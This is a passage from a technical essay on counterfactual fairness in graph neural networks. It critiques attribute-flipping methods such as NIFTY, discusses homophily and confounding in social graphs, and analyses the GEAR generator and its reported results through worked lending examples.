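A lender's files have the same problem if they cover only past clients. In the original equation, X = 2S + U, suppose that U takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often in both groups. The lender has records only for people it approved, which required a score of at least 4. In group 1, everyone with a U of 2 or more was approved, and their average score is 5.5. In group 0, only people with a U of 4 or 5 were approved, and their average score is 4.5. The gap in the files is one point, although the attribute's real effect is two. Using the gap as the effect would put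 Vera's counterfactual score at 4 instead of 3.

The noise is also no longer independent of the attribute in these files, averaging 3.5 in group 1 and 4.5 in group 0. With her true counterfactual score of 3, Vera would not have been in the files.

### The wider definition

In 2022, a year after NIFTY, Ma and colleagues criticized the flip. They object that the definition NIFTY uses disregards how other people's attributes affect the prediction and implicitly assumes that the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on features or edges. They doubt that the second assumption holds in practice, because they consider such effects "ubiquitous in real-world scenarios".

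Graph counterfactual fairness, their own definition, addresses both by comparing any two lists of attribute values, with features and edges recomputed for each. It makes two separable changes. It lets anyone's value change, in any combination, and it includes the effects of those changes on features and edges. NIFTY's global flip changes every node's attribute at once, so it goes beyond a single node, but it still leaves out those effects. If the attribute had no descendants among the other features and the edges, including the effects would make no difference. The wider definition would still be stricter than NIFTY's, because it would require Vera's representation to stay the same when only Omar's attribute changed.

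This standard is demanding, and computing it requires a causal model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this model is often unknown, so they train a generator in its place. Dai and colleagues use a weaker criterion, which requires only that the average prediction be the same whether everyone is set to one group or to the other. Kusner and colleagues had already warned against criteria that constrain only an average, because half the population could face strong discrimination while the other half received equally strong favour.

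### How edges respond

As an example of recomputing the edges, suppose two people have a tie with probability 0.6 if they are in the same group and 0.2 if they are in different groups. Each pair has a noise value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Same-group pairs have a tie if their noise is below 0.6, and mixed pairs if it is below 0.2. The noise represents everything else that brings two people together, such as having sat next to each other at school, and it stays the same in the counterfactual.

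Now change one person's group. Every pair that includes this person switches from same-group to mixed or the other way round.

| Pair before the change | What this implies about the noise | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, tie | below 0.6 | tie survives if noise is below 0.2: probability 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 |
| Same group, no tie | 0.6 or more | still no tie |
| Mixed, tie | below 0.2 | tie always survives |
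| Mixed, no tie | 0.2 or more | tie appears if noise is below 0.6: probability 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2 |

Suppose a person in group 1 could have ties with ten others in group 1 and ten people in group 0, and has the expected number of each, six and two. If the person's group changed to 0, an average of two of the six ties to group 1 would survive. Both ties to group 0 would survive, and an average of four of the eight missing ties to group 0 would form. The person would then have two ties to group 1 and six to group 0. Flipping the attribute leaves every tie unchanged, so it produces a member of group 0 with six ties to group 1 and two to group 0. Under the assumed probabilities, about one in 13,000 members of group 0 would have at least six ties to group 1 and at most two to their own group.

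Drawing new noise for every pair would give the same averages of two and six ties, but the result would describe a typical member of group 0 instead of this person. Only 2.4 of the eight original ties would remain on average, compared with four when the noise stays fixed.

Using one noise value per pair with two cut-offs is an assumption. Kusner and colleagues stress that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data. Other equations with the same link probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 could give a former same-group tie anywhere from a 0 to 1/3 probability of surviving, and a missing mixed tie a 1/2 to 3/4 probability of appearing. The equations in the example above change the fewest ties. A flip keeps every tie and adds none, which implies probabilities of 1 and 0, and no equations with these link rates can produce those values.

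A global flip, by contrast, gets all the edges right in this example. Changing everyone's group doesn't change which people match. The chance of a tie depends only on whether the groups match, so every tie stays as it was even though the attribute affects the edges. A global flip also gets the edges right in the synthetic graph of Ma and colleagues, where the probability of an edge depends on how similar two people's hidden traits are and on whether their groups match. It gets the features wrong, however, because they do change with a person's own attribute.

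This exception depends on symmetry between the groups. Suppose pairs within group 1 had a tie with probability 0.6 and pairs within group 0 with probability 0.4. A third of the ties within group 1 should then disappear when everyone changes group, but a global flip would keep them. An association that only members of group 1 may join creates this kind of difference. Symmetry does not help under the wider definition, which also covers lists in which only some people change group.

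When edges respond to the attribute, correcting the features is not enough. Suppose the lender knows the original equation and subtracts two points from the scores of everyone in group 1. Vera, Omar and Lucia, all in group 1, then have the values 3, 5 and 1, which are their true noise terms and do not depend on anyone's group. Vera's number after one layer is half her own value plus half her contacts' average, or ½ · 3 + ½ · 3 = 3. If Omar had been in group 0 and his tie with Vera had not existed, the corrected values would have been the same, but Lucia would have been Vera's only contact and Vera's number would have been ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2.

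### Deleting the column instead

When the no-descendants condition holds, a model that never sees anybody's attribute uses nothing that the attribute affects, so it exactly satisfies both the 2017 definition and the wider definition of Ma and colleagues for all 2ⁿ lists of attribute values. The lender could achieve this by deleting the attribute column before training. Training on flipped copies can at best reach the same result, and it usually only gets close because it relies on a penalty.

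When the condition fails, deleting the attribute column no longer guarantees fairness, and neither does flipping the attribute. A model without the column receives the same input from the original and the flipped copy, so it gives them the same representation however strongly the attribute affects savings or friendships, and comparing the two copies cannot reveal any unfairness.

Kusner and colleagues call the practice of leaving out the attribute *fairness through unawareness*, and their law-school experiment shows how it falls short. They compared four models by their typical error in predicting first-year grades:

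| Model | Error | Counterfactually fair under the assumed causal model? |
|---|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 | no |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 | no |
| Inferred "knowledge", independent of race and sex | 0.929 | yes |

The fourth model subtracted the parts of the test score and earlier grades that race and sex predicted, then used what remained. Its error was 0.918, and it is fair if the stronger assumptions behind that subtraction hold. A perfectly trained flip-based model would behave like the model in the second row.

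A lender could also make the condition true by deleting every feature that the attribute affects. Ceragioli and Primiero use this idea in a test that removes all effects of the attribute from a person's file, runs the classifier on what is left with the new attribute value, and compares the result with the original prediction. In one of their examples, changing a man's marital status from married to divorced removes his income and work experience but keeps his gender, test score and degree. The probability of a loan is 60 per cent both times, so the classifier passes. The test requires only the arrows of the causal graph, not its equations. But a classifier without an income figure may respond differently from one that receives the income the man would have had if divorced. The approach also leaves little to predict from. In the law-school data it would remove every feature, and if the attribute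 affects edges, the lender would have to discard the network too.

### What can be said for the flip

One argument for flip-based training over deleting the attribute is that the attribute may be needed for accuracy. In the law-school experiment, deleting race and sex raised the error from 0.873 to 0.894. Deletion is all or nothing, but flip-based training has a weight λ that controls how far the model may respond to the attribute, so a lender can choose a smaller λ to recover some accuracy. This is a real advantage, but it comes from allowing a controlled amount of unfairness, by the definition the method is meant to satisfy.

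A better argument for keeping the attribute is that a model may need it to correct for the attribute's effects. The fair lending rule in the opening example, X − 2S ≥ 4, cannot work without S. Kusner and colleagues needed each student's race and sex to subtract their effects from test scores. In their red-car insurance example, including race in the regression removes the unfair surcharge.

Training on flips penalises such corrections. Flipping S changes X − 2S but not X, so training pushes the model away from the fair score, X − 2S, and towards the unfair one, X. The need for correction is a good reason to keep the S column, but it is also a reason not to train on flips.

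*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* notes that a plain flip is also the correct counterfactual for a narrower question, in which the attribute changes only at the moment of application. By then Vera already has her savings and her friends, so changing her recorded group cannot affect them. Rahmattalabi (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise holds that an analyst has to specify when a hypothetical change occurs, because the soundness of the causal analysis depends on it. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications make this kind of change, since they alter what the employer perceives but not the applicant's past. For the lender, the flip then measures whether the model responds to the group recorded in the file, not whether prejudice had already lowered the savings score. A lender who cares only about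 the recorded group could still delete it from the file.

However, deleting the attribute is not always possible. In the comments that Garg and colleagues studied, the identity term was part of the sentence, and removing it could destroy the meaning. An outside auditor may have access to a finished model but be unable to retrain it. Flipping the attribute is then an easy test, and if the output changes, the model uses the attribute. If the output stays the same, the model may still be unfair, as in the case of the rule X ≥ 4.

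## What happens when the attribute is correlated with the connections?

A model's predictions can stay the same after every flip and still treat two groups differently, because a flip leaves every other clue to a person's group in place. In a table of unrelated applicants, those clues are features such as the savings score. A graph adds the applicant's contacts. If members of group 1 mostly know one another, Vera's contacts are strong evidence that she belongs to it, and flipping her attribute doesn't change who they are.

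### Flip invariance and independence

A representation is *flip-invariant* if changing the recorded attribute does not change it, as NIFTY's Definition 1 requires. It is *independent* of the attribute if its distribution is the same in both groups. *Mutual information*, I(s; z), is the average number of bits of information that the representation z provides about the attribute s. It is zero only when the two are independent.

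Independence is the stronger condition that Agarwal and colleagues use to prove their Proposition 1, on classifiers that work from fair representations. The classifier sees a person only through z, so its prediction ŷ cannot carry more information about s than z does:

0 ≤ I(s; ŷ) ≤ I(s; z)

If I(s; z) is zero, I(s; ŷ) must be zero too. This step is correct, but its premise, I(s; z) = 0, does not follow from Definition 1.

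Independence does not imply flip invariance either. The fair lending score X − 2S is independent of S, but a flip changes it.

In one test on the Credit defaulter graph, NIFTY cut the *flip rate*, the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes when the sensitive attribute is flipped, from 6.03 to 0.02 per cent. The statistical parity gap only fell from 12.7 to 11.8 percentage points. It would be zero if the predictions carried no information about the group, so this model's node representations still depend on the group, although Agarwal and colleagues take the smaller group gaps in their results as a sign that representations no longer do.

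Three small calculations show how a graph can produce this result. Their numbers are illustrative and do not come from any dataset.

### Contacts who reveal the group

Let m be the share of a person's contacts who belong to group 1. It is 0.8 for everyone in group 1 and 0.2 for everyone in group 0. An encoder computes one number from m and the person's own attribute:

z = a·s + b·m

| | Person in group 1 | Person in group 0 |
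|---|---|---|
| As recorded | a + 0.8b | 0.2b |
| That person flipped | 0.8b | a + 0.2b |
| Everyone flipped | 0.2b | a + 0.8b |

A single flip changes z by a, so the encoder satisfies Definition 1 only if a = 0. Then z = b·m, which is 0.8b in one group and 0.2b in the other. With b = 1, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies every applicant's group correctly. If the groups are equally large, z contains one full bit of information about s, the maximum for a binary attribute, even though Definition 1 holds exactly.

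A global flip changes z by a + 0.6b. An encoder with a = 0 therefore fails the global flip test unless b is also zero, while one with a = −0.6b passes because the two effects cancel. Both groups then have z = 0.2b, so there is no gap between them. But this encoder fails the single flip test, because flipping one node's attribute changes its output by 0.6b.

Whether the cancelling encoder is fair to Vera depends on why she has her contacts. If her group shaped her friendships, then as a member of group 0 she might have had 20 per cent of her contacts in group 1. Her number would then be 0.2b in either group, and the cancellation would be right. If she would have kept the same contacts, her number would rise from 0.2b to 0.8b, and the encoder would treat her differently because of her group. We can't tell which of these is true from either kind of flip.

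The cancellation also requires the two groups to be mirror images of each other. Suppose five sixths of a lender's applicants are in group 1, and m is 0.9 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0. A global flip then changes z by a + 0.8b in group 1 and by a in group 0, so a model passes exactly only if a = b = 0. If accuracy requires a nonzero b and the penalty is the average squared change, the penalty is smallest at a = −0.67b. Training on global flips therefore reverses the gap, from 0.4b in favor of group 1 when a = 0 to 0.27b in favor of group 0.

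### One's own group among one's contacts

Some information about the group survives a global flip even without homophily. If 80 per cent of applicants belong to group 1, 20 per cent belong to group 0, and friendships form at random, then m, the share of a person's contacts in group 1, is about 0.8 for everyone and reveals nothing on its own. But the share of a person's contacts who belong to that person's own group, r, is about 0.8 in the majority and 0.2 in the minority, and a global flip leaves it unchanged.

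A global flip never changes r, because a person and all their contacts switch groups together. An encoder that outputs r would therefore pass the test perfectly, even though r reveals the person's group. If each applicant has 25 contacts, guessing "majority" whenever r is above one half is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

A GNN can easily compute r, which equals |s + m − 1|. This is m for people in group 1 and 1 − m for people in group 0. One layer can produce the two numbers σ(s + m − 1) and σ(1 − s − m), where σ replaces negative values with zero, and the next layer can add them. A global flip swaps the two numbers, so their sum stays the same.

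In this example, the attribute has no effect on any tie. If it has no effect on the features either, the globally flipped graph is the true counterfactual for a world in which everybody changed group at once, but not for one in which only Vera did. If only Vera changed group, she would keep her friends and her r would drop from 0.8 to 0.2. A classifier that used r could then change its decision, and flipping only her attribute would reveal the change.

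Deleting the attribute column would also block this route, since a GNN cannot compute r without s. But when ties are homophilous, information about the group can still reach the GNN through other features.

### How averaging strengthens a weak proxy

A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the attribute and can stand in for it. Suppose a lender has deleted the attribute column but keeps a feature whose average is half a standard deviation higher in group 1. The two groups are the same size, and the feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in each. On its own, this feature is a weak predictor of group membership. Its *AUC*, the chance that a random member of group 1 has a higher value than a random member of group 0, is about 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

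A GNN averages the feature over a person's contacts. Suppose everyone has 25 contacts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being from the same group, and the feature's average is 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The expected average over the contacts is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 for a member of group 1 and 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1 for a member of group 0. Averaging reduces the difference between the groups from 0.5 to 0.3, but it reduces the noise much more. One contact's feature has a variance of 1.04, with 1 from individual differences and 0.04 from uncertainty about the contact's group. The average of 25 has a standard deviation of √(1.04 / 25) ≈ 0.204. The groups are therefore 0.3 / 0.204 ≈ 1.47 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is about 0.85.

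The result depends heavily on the share of same-group contacts:

| What the model sees | Separation in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Own feature only | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Average of 25 contacts, 50% same-group | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of 25 contacts, 60% same-group | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average of 25 contacts, 80% same-group | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Average of 25 contacts, 90% same-group | 1.98 | 0.92 |

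When 60 per cent of a person's contacts share their group, averaging loses about as much information about the group as it gains. Averaging hides the group when the share is lower and exposes it when the share is higher. The AUC also depends on the number of contacts, and is only 0.68 with five contacts at 80 per cent. The calculation assumes that contacts resemble each other only through their group. If their features have a further correlation of 0.1, the separation for 25 contacts falls from 1.47 to about 0.81.

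Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, report a pattern that fits the table. Their model has a setting that controls how strongly it makes connected nodes alike. Raising this setting widened the statistical parity gap on the German credit graph, where 81 per cent of edges join people of the same gender, and narrowed it on the Bail graph, where 52 per cent join people of the same race. They give the same explanation, that smoothing over mixed edges brings the two groups' predictions together. The two graphs differ in many other ways, so this is only supporting evidence.

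Leaving out the attribute does not remove its influence on a GNN, which *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls a recurring observation in the field. Because neighbours can reveal the attribute, data analysts sometimes use them to fill in values that people did not report. Lina and Silva (2023), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes*, illustrate the risk with a toy credit graph in which some people's gender is missing. Among the people with a recorded gender, ΔSP is 0.25. Giving each of the others the gender of most of their neighbours lowers it to 0.09, but another way of filling the gaps raises it to 0.47. So neighbours can reveal the group well enough to bias a model but still be too unreliable for auditing it. Lina and Silva expect the most errors for people with few connections, which agrees with the weaker result for five contacts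 above.

### Four reasons for the correlation

None of these calculations depended on what had brought the contacts together. The true counterfactual does.

The attribute may affect who connects to whom, as with the association that only members of group 1 may join. The counterfactual then has to change Vera's edges too, but flipping only her attribute leaves them unchanged.

Connections can also influence the attribute. Friends cannot change a person's race or age, but they can affect religion or place of residence. If Vera took up her religion because of her friends, a different religion would not undo the friendships that came first, so a flip is right to keep them. The flip can still go wrong, because friends usually influence each other. Suppose eight of Vera's ten friends share her religion, and three of them took it up because of her. If she had followed the other religion, those three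 might have followed her there, and five of her ten friends would have shared her religion. Flipping only Vera's record leaves her with two. In this case, other people's attributes are descendants of hers. Her friends' influence on her religion also breaks the assumption by Ma and colleagues that nothing in the model causes the attribute.

*Empirical Models of Social Learning in a Large, Evolving Network* treats networks and personal attributes as continuously influencing each other, because people form and drop ties based on similarity and some attributes spread along existing ties. A counterfactual for such a network has to specify when the attribute changed and how both processes unfold from then on.

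A third possibility is that the attribute and the connections share a cause. Suppose there are two towns of equal size, North and South. In North 80 per cent of people grow up in religion 1, in South 20 per cent do, and everyone makes friends at random within their own town. The share of same-religion friendships is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if people mixed at random across both towns. Religion caused none of these friendships, because a resident of North who had grown up in the other religion would have had the same friends. The flip is therefore correct to leave the edges unchanged, and a method that redrew them to match the typical member of the other religion would introduce an error. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* names shared environments of this kind, alongside homophily, as a main source of confounding in studies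 of how health habits spread.

In the two towns, a model that uses only the share of friends in religion 1 can be counterfactually fair without achieving parity, because that share doesn't depend on the person's own religion.

Finally, whoever built the graph may have connected people with similar features, as in the German, Bail and Credit graphs. The counterfactual edges then come from applying the same rule to the updated features. Suppose a lender connects applicants whose savings scores differ by at most one point, with X = 2S + U as before. Vera's score of 5 connects her to everyone between 4 and 6. Her counterfactual score of 3 would connect her to everyone between 2 and 4, so she would keep only the neighbours who score exactly 4.

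A global flip also gets edges wrong here, although it gets them right when ties depend only on whether two people's groups match. Take an applicant in group 1 with U = 3 and one in group 0 with U = 5. Both have a score of 5, so they share an edge. If everyone changed group, their scores would be 3 and 7 and the edge would disappear. Every mixed edge in this graph would disappear in the same way, but a global flip keeps them all. For a pair with U₁ in group 1 and U₀ in group 0, the score difference is U₁ − U₀ + 2 before the change and U₁ − U₀ − 2 after it. These two values are 4 apart, so they can't both be within one point of zero, as an edge requires.

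### Why the causes are hard to separate

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) considers why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example may have inspired him. They may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both joined a thrill-seekers' club with a public membership list. They may have met through a shared love of roller coasters, which comes from an unrecorded taste for thrills. Or both may jump because the bridge is collapsing. These explanations imply different outcomes if someone held Joey back, but they can produce the same observed data.

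The difficult case is when the taste for thrills is unrecorded, which Shalizi and Thomas call *latent homophily*. Their argument also applies to the lender. Suppose the unrecorded trait is carelessness with money, and Omar defaults one year and his friend Vera the next. Omar's default suggests that he is careless. Since friends tend to be alike in this, it also suggests that Vera is careless and so more likely to default. Omar's default therefore predicts Vera's even if he has no influence on her.

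Shalizi and Thomas prove that no amount of observational data can separate influence from latent homophily without further assumptions. Controlling for Vera's own earlier defaults doesn't help, because they are only an imperfect measure of her carelessness. Nor does adding a third friend, or assuming that all the relationships are linear with independent noise. To estimate the influence, an analyst has to record the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect friendships. Shalizi and Thomas discuss an earlier study that compared users of an online service who matched on 46 recorded characteristics, and note that latent homophily could still account for part of the apparent influence.

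*Longitudinal analysis of large social networks* argues that data over time make it easier to distinguish homophily from influence, and most studies of homophily have used a single snapshot. Dates show whether a friendship began before or after a change in behaviour. But the proof by Shalizi and Thomas already assumes that the analyst observes everyone repeatedly, so dates alone cannot reveal a hidden trait that drives both the friendship and the behaviour. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (2016), by Edward McFowland and Shalizi, addresses this problem by estimating people's hidden positions from the network.

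A counterfactual depends on whether connected people influence each other or are merely alike. If Omar's habits influence Vera's, changing Omar's group can change Vera's savings, so her record needs updating. Her record should stay as it is if the two are merely alike. The same ambiguity affects sensitive attributes that can change, such as religion, because friends who share a religion may have converted each other or become friends because they already shared it. Friends can't change each other's race, but a similar problem remains because an unrecorded home town can produce the same pattern of ties as a preference for one's own group.

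Shalizi and Thomas also show the reverse error. When people choose friends who share a trait and then imitate those friends, the trait can strongly predict behaviour it doesn't directly affect. Members of group 1 might default more often only because a habit of late payment happened to spread among them. A model trained on these data would learn to associate group 1 with default. To decide what Vera would have done as a member of group 0, we would then need to know who her friends would have been and what had spread among them.

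### Measuring homophily against chance

The size of the correlation can be measured even if its causes can't be identified. The usual first measure is the share of edges that join two people from the same group. Ma and colleagues count 162,821 same-group and 149,049 mixed edges in Bail, a share of 52 per cent. In their version of Credit, the counts are 120,750 and 16,627, a share of 88 per cent.

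These shares mean little without the sizes of the groups. If a fraction p of people belong to group 1 and ties form at random, the expected share of same-group edges is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 50 per cent for two equal groups and 82 per cent for groups of 90 and 10 per cent. (The formula assumes that both groups have the same number of edges per person. Otherwise p should be the fraction of edge ends that belong to group 1.)

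*Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) corrects for group size by dividing the probability of an edge between two nodes in the same group by the probability of an edge between two nodes in different groups. A ratio of 1 means edges are unrelated to the attribute. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues list group sizes in their tables of dataset statistics, so the next table shows the ratio calculated from the two edge counts for several possible group sizes.

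| Group sizes | Same-group share expected by chance | Ratio for Credit (88% observed) | Ratio for Bail (52% observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 7.3 | 1.09 |
| 60 / 40 | 52% | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| 80 / 20 | 68% | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| 90 / 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 95 / 5 | 90.5% | 0.8 | 0.11 |

For Bail, the share expected by chance is at least 50 per cent whatever the group sizes, so 52 per cent is at most two points above it. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' description of all three graphs as having high homophily on the sensitive attribute.

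Whether Credit shows homophily depends on the relative sizes of its two age groups, 25 or under and over 25. If the younger group made up 6.5 per cent of the people, chance alone would produce a same-group share of 88 per cent. That share would indicate homophily if the younger group were larger, and more mixing than expected by chance if it were smaller. Papers also use the name Credit for different graphs. Agarwal and colleagues list 1,436,858 edges and Ma and colleagues 137,377, while Zhu and colleagues report a same-group share of 97 per cent.

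For the German credit graph, Wang and colleagues report that a same-gender pair is 0.958 times as likely as a mixed pair to have no edge. If this figure, the 81 per cent share and the count of 22,242 edges all describe the same graph, they imply that just under 60 per cent of edges would join same-gender pairs by chance. Same-gender pairs would then be about three times as likely as mixed pairs to have an edge, which is substantial homophily.

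In Ma and colleagues' synthetic graph, each person has a 40 per cent chance of being in group 1. If edges were independent of group, we would expect 52 per cent of them to connect people in the same group. Ma and colleagues count 2,379 out of 4,120, or 58 per cent. Their published rule for drawing edges does not explain the excess, because it raises the odds of an edge by only 1 per cent when two people are in the same group.

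A single share of same-group edges for the whole graph can also hide differences between the groups. If the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of people and ties are random, 68 per cent of all edges are same-group edges, but the share is 80 per cent for people in the majority and 20 per cent for those in the minority. This difference made it possible to identify the group from r earlier, in a graph with a homophily ratio of exactly 1.

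### Flipped nodes that resemble nobody

In a strongly homophilous graph, flipping one person's attribute produces someone unlike anyone in the data. In the earlier example, each applicant has 25 contacts, and each contact has an 80 per cent chance of being from the applicant's own group. A typical member of group 1 therefore has 20 contacts in group 1. Flipping that person's attribute produces a member of group 0 with 20 contacts in group 1. Only about one real member of group 0 in five billion would have that many, so a dataset of 1,000 or 30,000 people almost certainly won't contain one. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* criticises flipping because it yields counterfactuals that "do not truly exist" and can hurt a model's performance.

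Such nodes weaken the training. Real applicants have either s = 1 and m near 0.8 or s = 0 and m near 0.2. The single-flip penalty compares the first group with imaginary applicants who have s = 0 and m near 0.8, and the second with imaginary applicants who have s = 1 and m near 0.2. It never compares the two real groups with each other, so a model can satisfy it by using m instead of s to tell them apart, without changing its predictions for real applicants.

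A high flip rate is also harder to interpret when the attribute is correlated with the connections. Suppose the model was trained without any labeled examples of group 0 members with 20 contacts in group 1. If its prediction for such a person changes under the flip, the model may be responding to the group or behaving erratically on an input unlike any in its training data.

Flipping everyone's attribute avoids unusual neighbourhoods when the two groups have the same size and pattern of ties. A member of group 1 then becomes a member of group 0 whose contacts are mostly in group 0, as is common. But the other features stay the same, so the applicant may still have savings that are rare in the new group. If the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population and ties are random, a global flip turns a typical majority member into a minority member with 20 minority contacts out of 25. The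 chance of a minority member having such a neighbourhood is again about one in five billion.

A flipped node can be rare and still be correct, since a true counterfactual does not have to resemble anyone in the data. In the example of the two towns, though, flipped nodes are not rare, because one in five residents of North belongs to the minority religion there and has the same kind of friends as everyone else in town. A lender can check for such people by counting the members of group 0 who have contacts like Vera's. If there are many, the flipped Vera is at least a plausible applicant. If there are none, then probably either the attribute shaped the ties or some other cause almost fully determines both. The lender would also have no real cases from which to learn how the flipped Vera would repay.

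## Can the missing consequences of a flip be generated?

In 2022, Ma and colleagues proposed GEAR, which trains on altered copies, as NIFTY does, but also tries to change whatever else the sensitive attribute would have changed. A neural network learns from the graph how features and edges vary with the attribute, so nobody has to write down the causal equations. The network then generates a version of each person's surroundings in which someone belongs to a different group.

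### How GEAR makes its copies

GEAR starts by cutting out a small subgraph around each person, because modelling a large graph all at once would take too much computation. It chooses the subgraph by *personalised PageRank*, which can be pictured as a walker who starts at Vera, follows a random edge at each step, and occasionally jumps back to her. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there, which is highest for people close to Vera and connected to her by many routes. GEAR keeps the 20 highest-scoring nodes, including Vera, and the edges among them.

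The walker follows the real edges, so these 20 people are near Vera in the actual graph. Someone she would have met only as a member of group 0 is probably not among them, and no later step can add that person.

A *graph variational autoencoder* then learns to compress and rebuild these subgraphs. Its encoder turns each node into a latent code h, which is a list of numbers. Its decoder rebuilds the features and edges from the codes H and the attribute values S of all 20 nodes. Training minimises

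Lᵣ = E[ −log p(X, A | H, S) ] + KL[ q(H | X, A) ‖ p(H) ]

The first term is large when the decoder gives the real features and edges a low probability. In the second term, KL measures how far the distribution of the codes is from a standard bell curve. The procedure imitates Pearl's three steps, with encoding as abduction, changing S as action, and decoding as prediction.

The imitation works only if the codes leave out what the attribute contributed. Suppose Vera's code recorded her savings score of 5. The decoder could rebuild her file without using S, so it would still return 5 after her group changed, and the generated copy would be a plain flip. If her code recorded U = 3 instead, the decoder would have to learn to add two points for group 1, and it would return the correct score of 3 for group 0.

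To push the codes towards U, GEAR trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to predict from the codes which of four ranges contains the share of the subgraph in group 1. The encoder is trained to produce codes that make this prediction less accurate. The combined loss is Lᵣ + βL_d, where L_d measures the discriminator's success and β is 10. One person's group changes the share in a 20-node subgraph by only 0.05, so in a mixed neighbourhood a code could retain some trace of that group without helping the discriminator much. Removing every trace is also right only if the attribute is exogenous. If region of birth caused part of the savings gap, GEAR would treat that part as an effect of group membership too.

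After training the autoencoder, GEAR makes two kinds of copy of the subgraph. *Self-perturbation* changes Vera's sensitive attribute and leaves the other 19 people's unchanged. *Neighbour-perturbation* keeps Vera's attribute and draws random values for the other 19. In both cases, the decoder produces new features and edges for the whole subgraph.

Vera's attribute and her contacts' attributes change separately, so an encoder can't pass just because their effects cancel, as it can under a global flip. Ma and colleagues give this as one reason GEAR should outperform NIFTY.

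Finally, one encoder computes Vera's representation from the original subgraph (z), from the self-perturbed copy (z̄) and from two neighbour-perturbed copies, whose representations GEAR averages (z̲). The fairness penalty, averaged over all nodes, is

L_f = (1 − λₛ) · d(z, z̄) + λₛ · d(z, z̲)

where d is a distance such as the cosine distance and λₛ is 0.4. The full loss is

L = L_p + λ · L_f + μ‖θ‖²

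L_p is the ordinary classification error on the real labels, λ is 0.6, and the last term slightly discourages large weights θ. With a classification error of 0.5 and distances of 0.05 and 0.10, the penalty is 0.6 · 0.05 + 0.4 · 0.10 = 0.07, and the loss without the last term is 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.07 = 0.542.

Averaging the neighbour-perturbed copies before comparing them can hide their effects on Vera's representation. If the two copies move it equally far in opposite directions, their average equals z and the penalty for both is zero.

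### The 2022 experiment

Ma and colleagues compared GEAR with NIFTY and with ordinary GNNs, including a graph convolutional network (GCN) and Hamilton and colleagues' GraphSAGE. They used a synthetic graph of 2,000 people and the Bail and Credit graphs. The table shows δCF, the share of predictions that changed when counterfactual data replaced the original graph. It also includes two reduced versions of GEAR, one that leaves the sensitive attribute unchanged and one that simply flips it instead of generating graphs.

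| Model | Synthetic | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.042 |
| NIFTY with GCN | 0.208 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 0.147 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| GEAR without perturbations | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| GEAR with plain flips | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| GEAR | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

GEAR had the lowest δCF on all three graphs, while NIFTY doubled the GCN's δCF on the synthetic graph. GEAR lost little or no accuracy. On the synthetic graph it classified 71.8 per cent of nodes correctly, compared with 71.2 per cent for GraphSAGE and 66.4 per cent for NIFTY with GraphSAGE. But NIFTY with GraphSAGE had a smaller statistical parity gap between groups than GEAR on both Bail (4.7 percentage points against 5.8) and Credit (9.4 against 10.4).

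The reduced versions show that the generator accounts for only 2 to 5 per cent of GEAR's improvement in δCF over GraphSAGE. On the synthetic graph, δCF fell by 0.170 from GraphSAGE to GEAR. The version without perturbations achieved 0.160 of this, plain flips added 0.006, and generated graphs added the last 0.004. The three contributions were 0.061, 0.020 and 0.004 on Bail, and 0.034, 0.024 and 0.003 on Credit.

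It did remove more than half of what remained after plain flips, lowering the score from 0.006 to 0.002. In a graph of 2,000 people, that means four predictions change instead of twelve. But the standard deviations across the ten runs were 0.003 and 0.002, so the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

It is less clear why GEAR without any perturbations did so well on the synthetic graph. That version still differs from plain GraphSAGE (for example, it works on trimmed subgraphs), but Ma and colleagues don't test these differences separately. The perturbations mattered more on Bail and Credit, especially those that changed the neighbours. Leaving out neighbour-perturbation raised δCF to 0.022 on Bail and 0.020 on Credit, while leaving out self-perturbation raised it to 0.014 and 0.016.

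The synthetic graph also gave the generator little to do with edges, because Ma and colleagues gave group matches a weight, a, of only 0.01 in their rule for drawing them. Two people with unrelated traits then connect with a probability of 50 per cent if their groups differ and 50.25 per cent if they match. With the noise held fixed, a change of group would alter about one in 400 of a person's possible ties. (The rule as printed would connect roughly half of the two million pairs, but the graph has only 4,120 edges, so some further step must have removed most of them.)

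Group membership shifts each of the 25 features by a random amount, typically as large as the natural spread between people. A plain flip gets all 25 features wrong, but training on plain flips still came within 0.004 of the full method.

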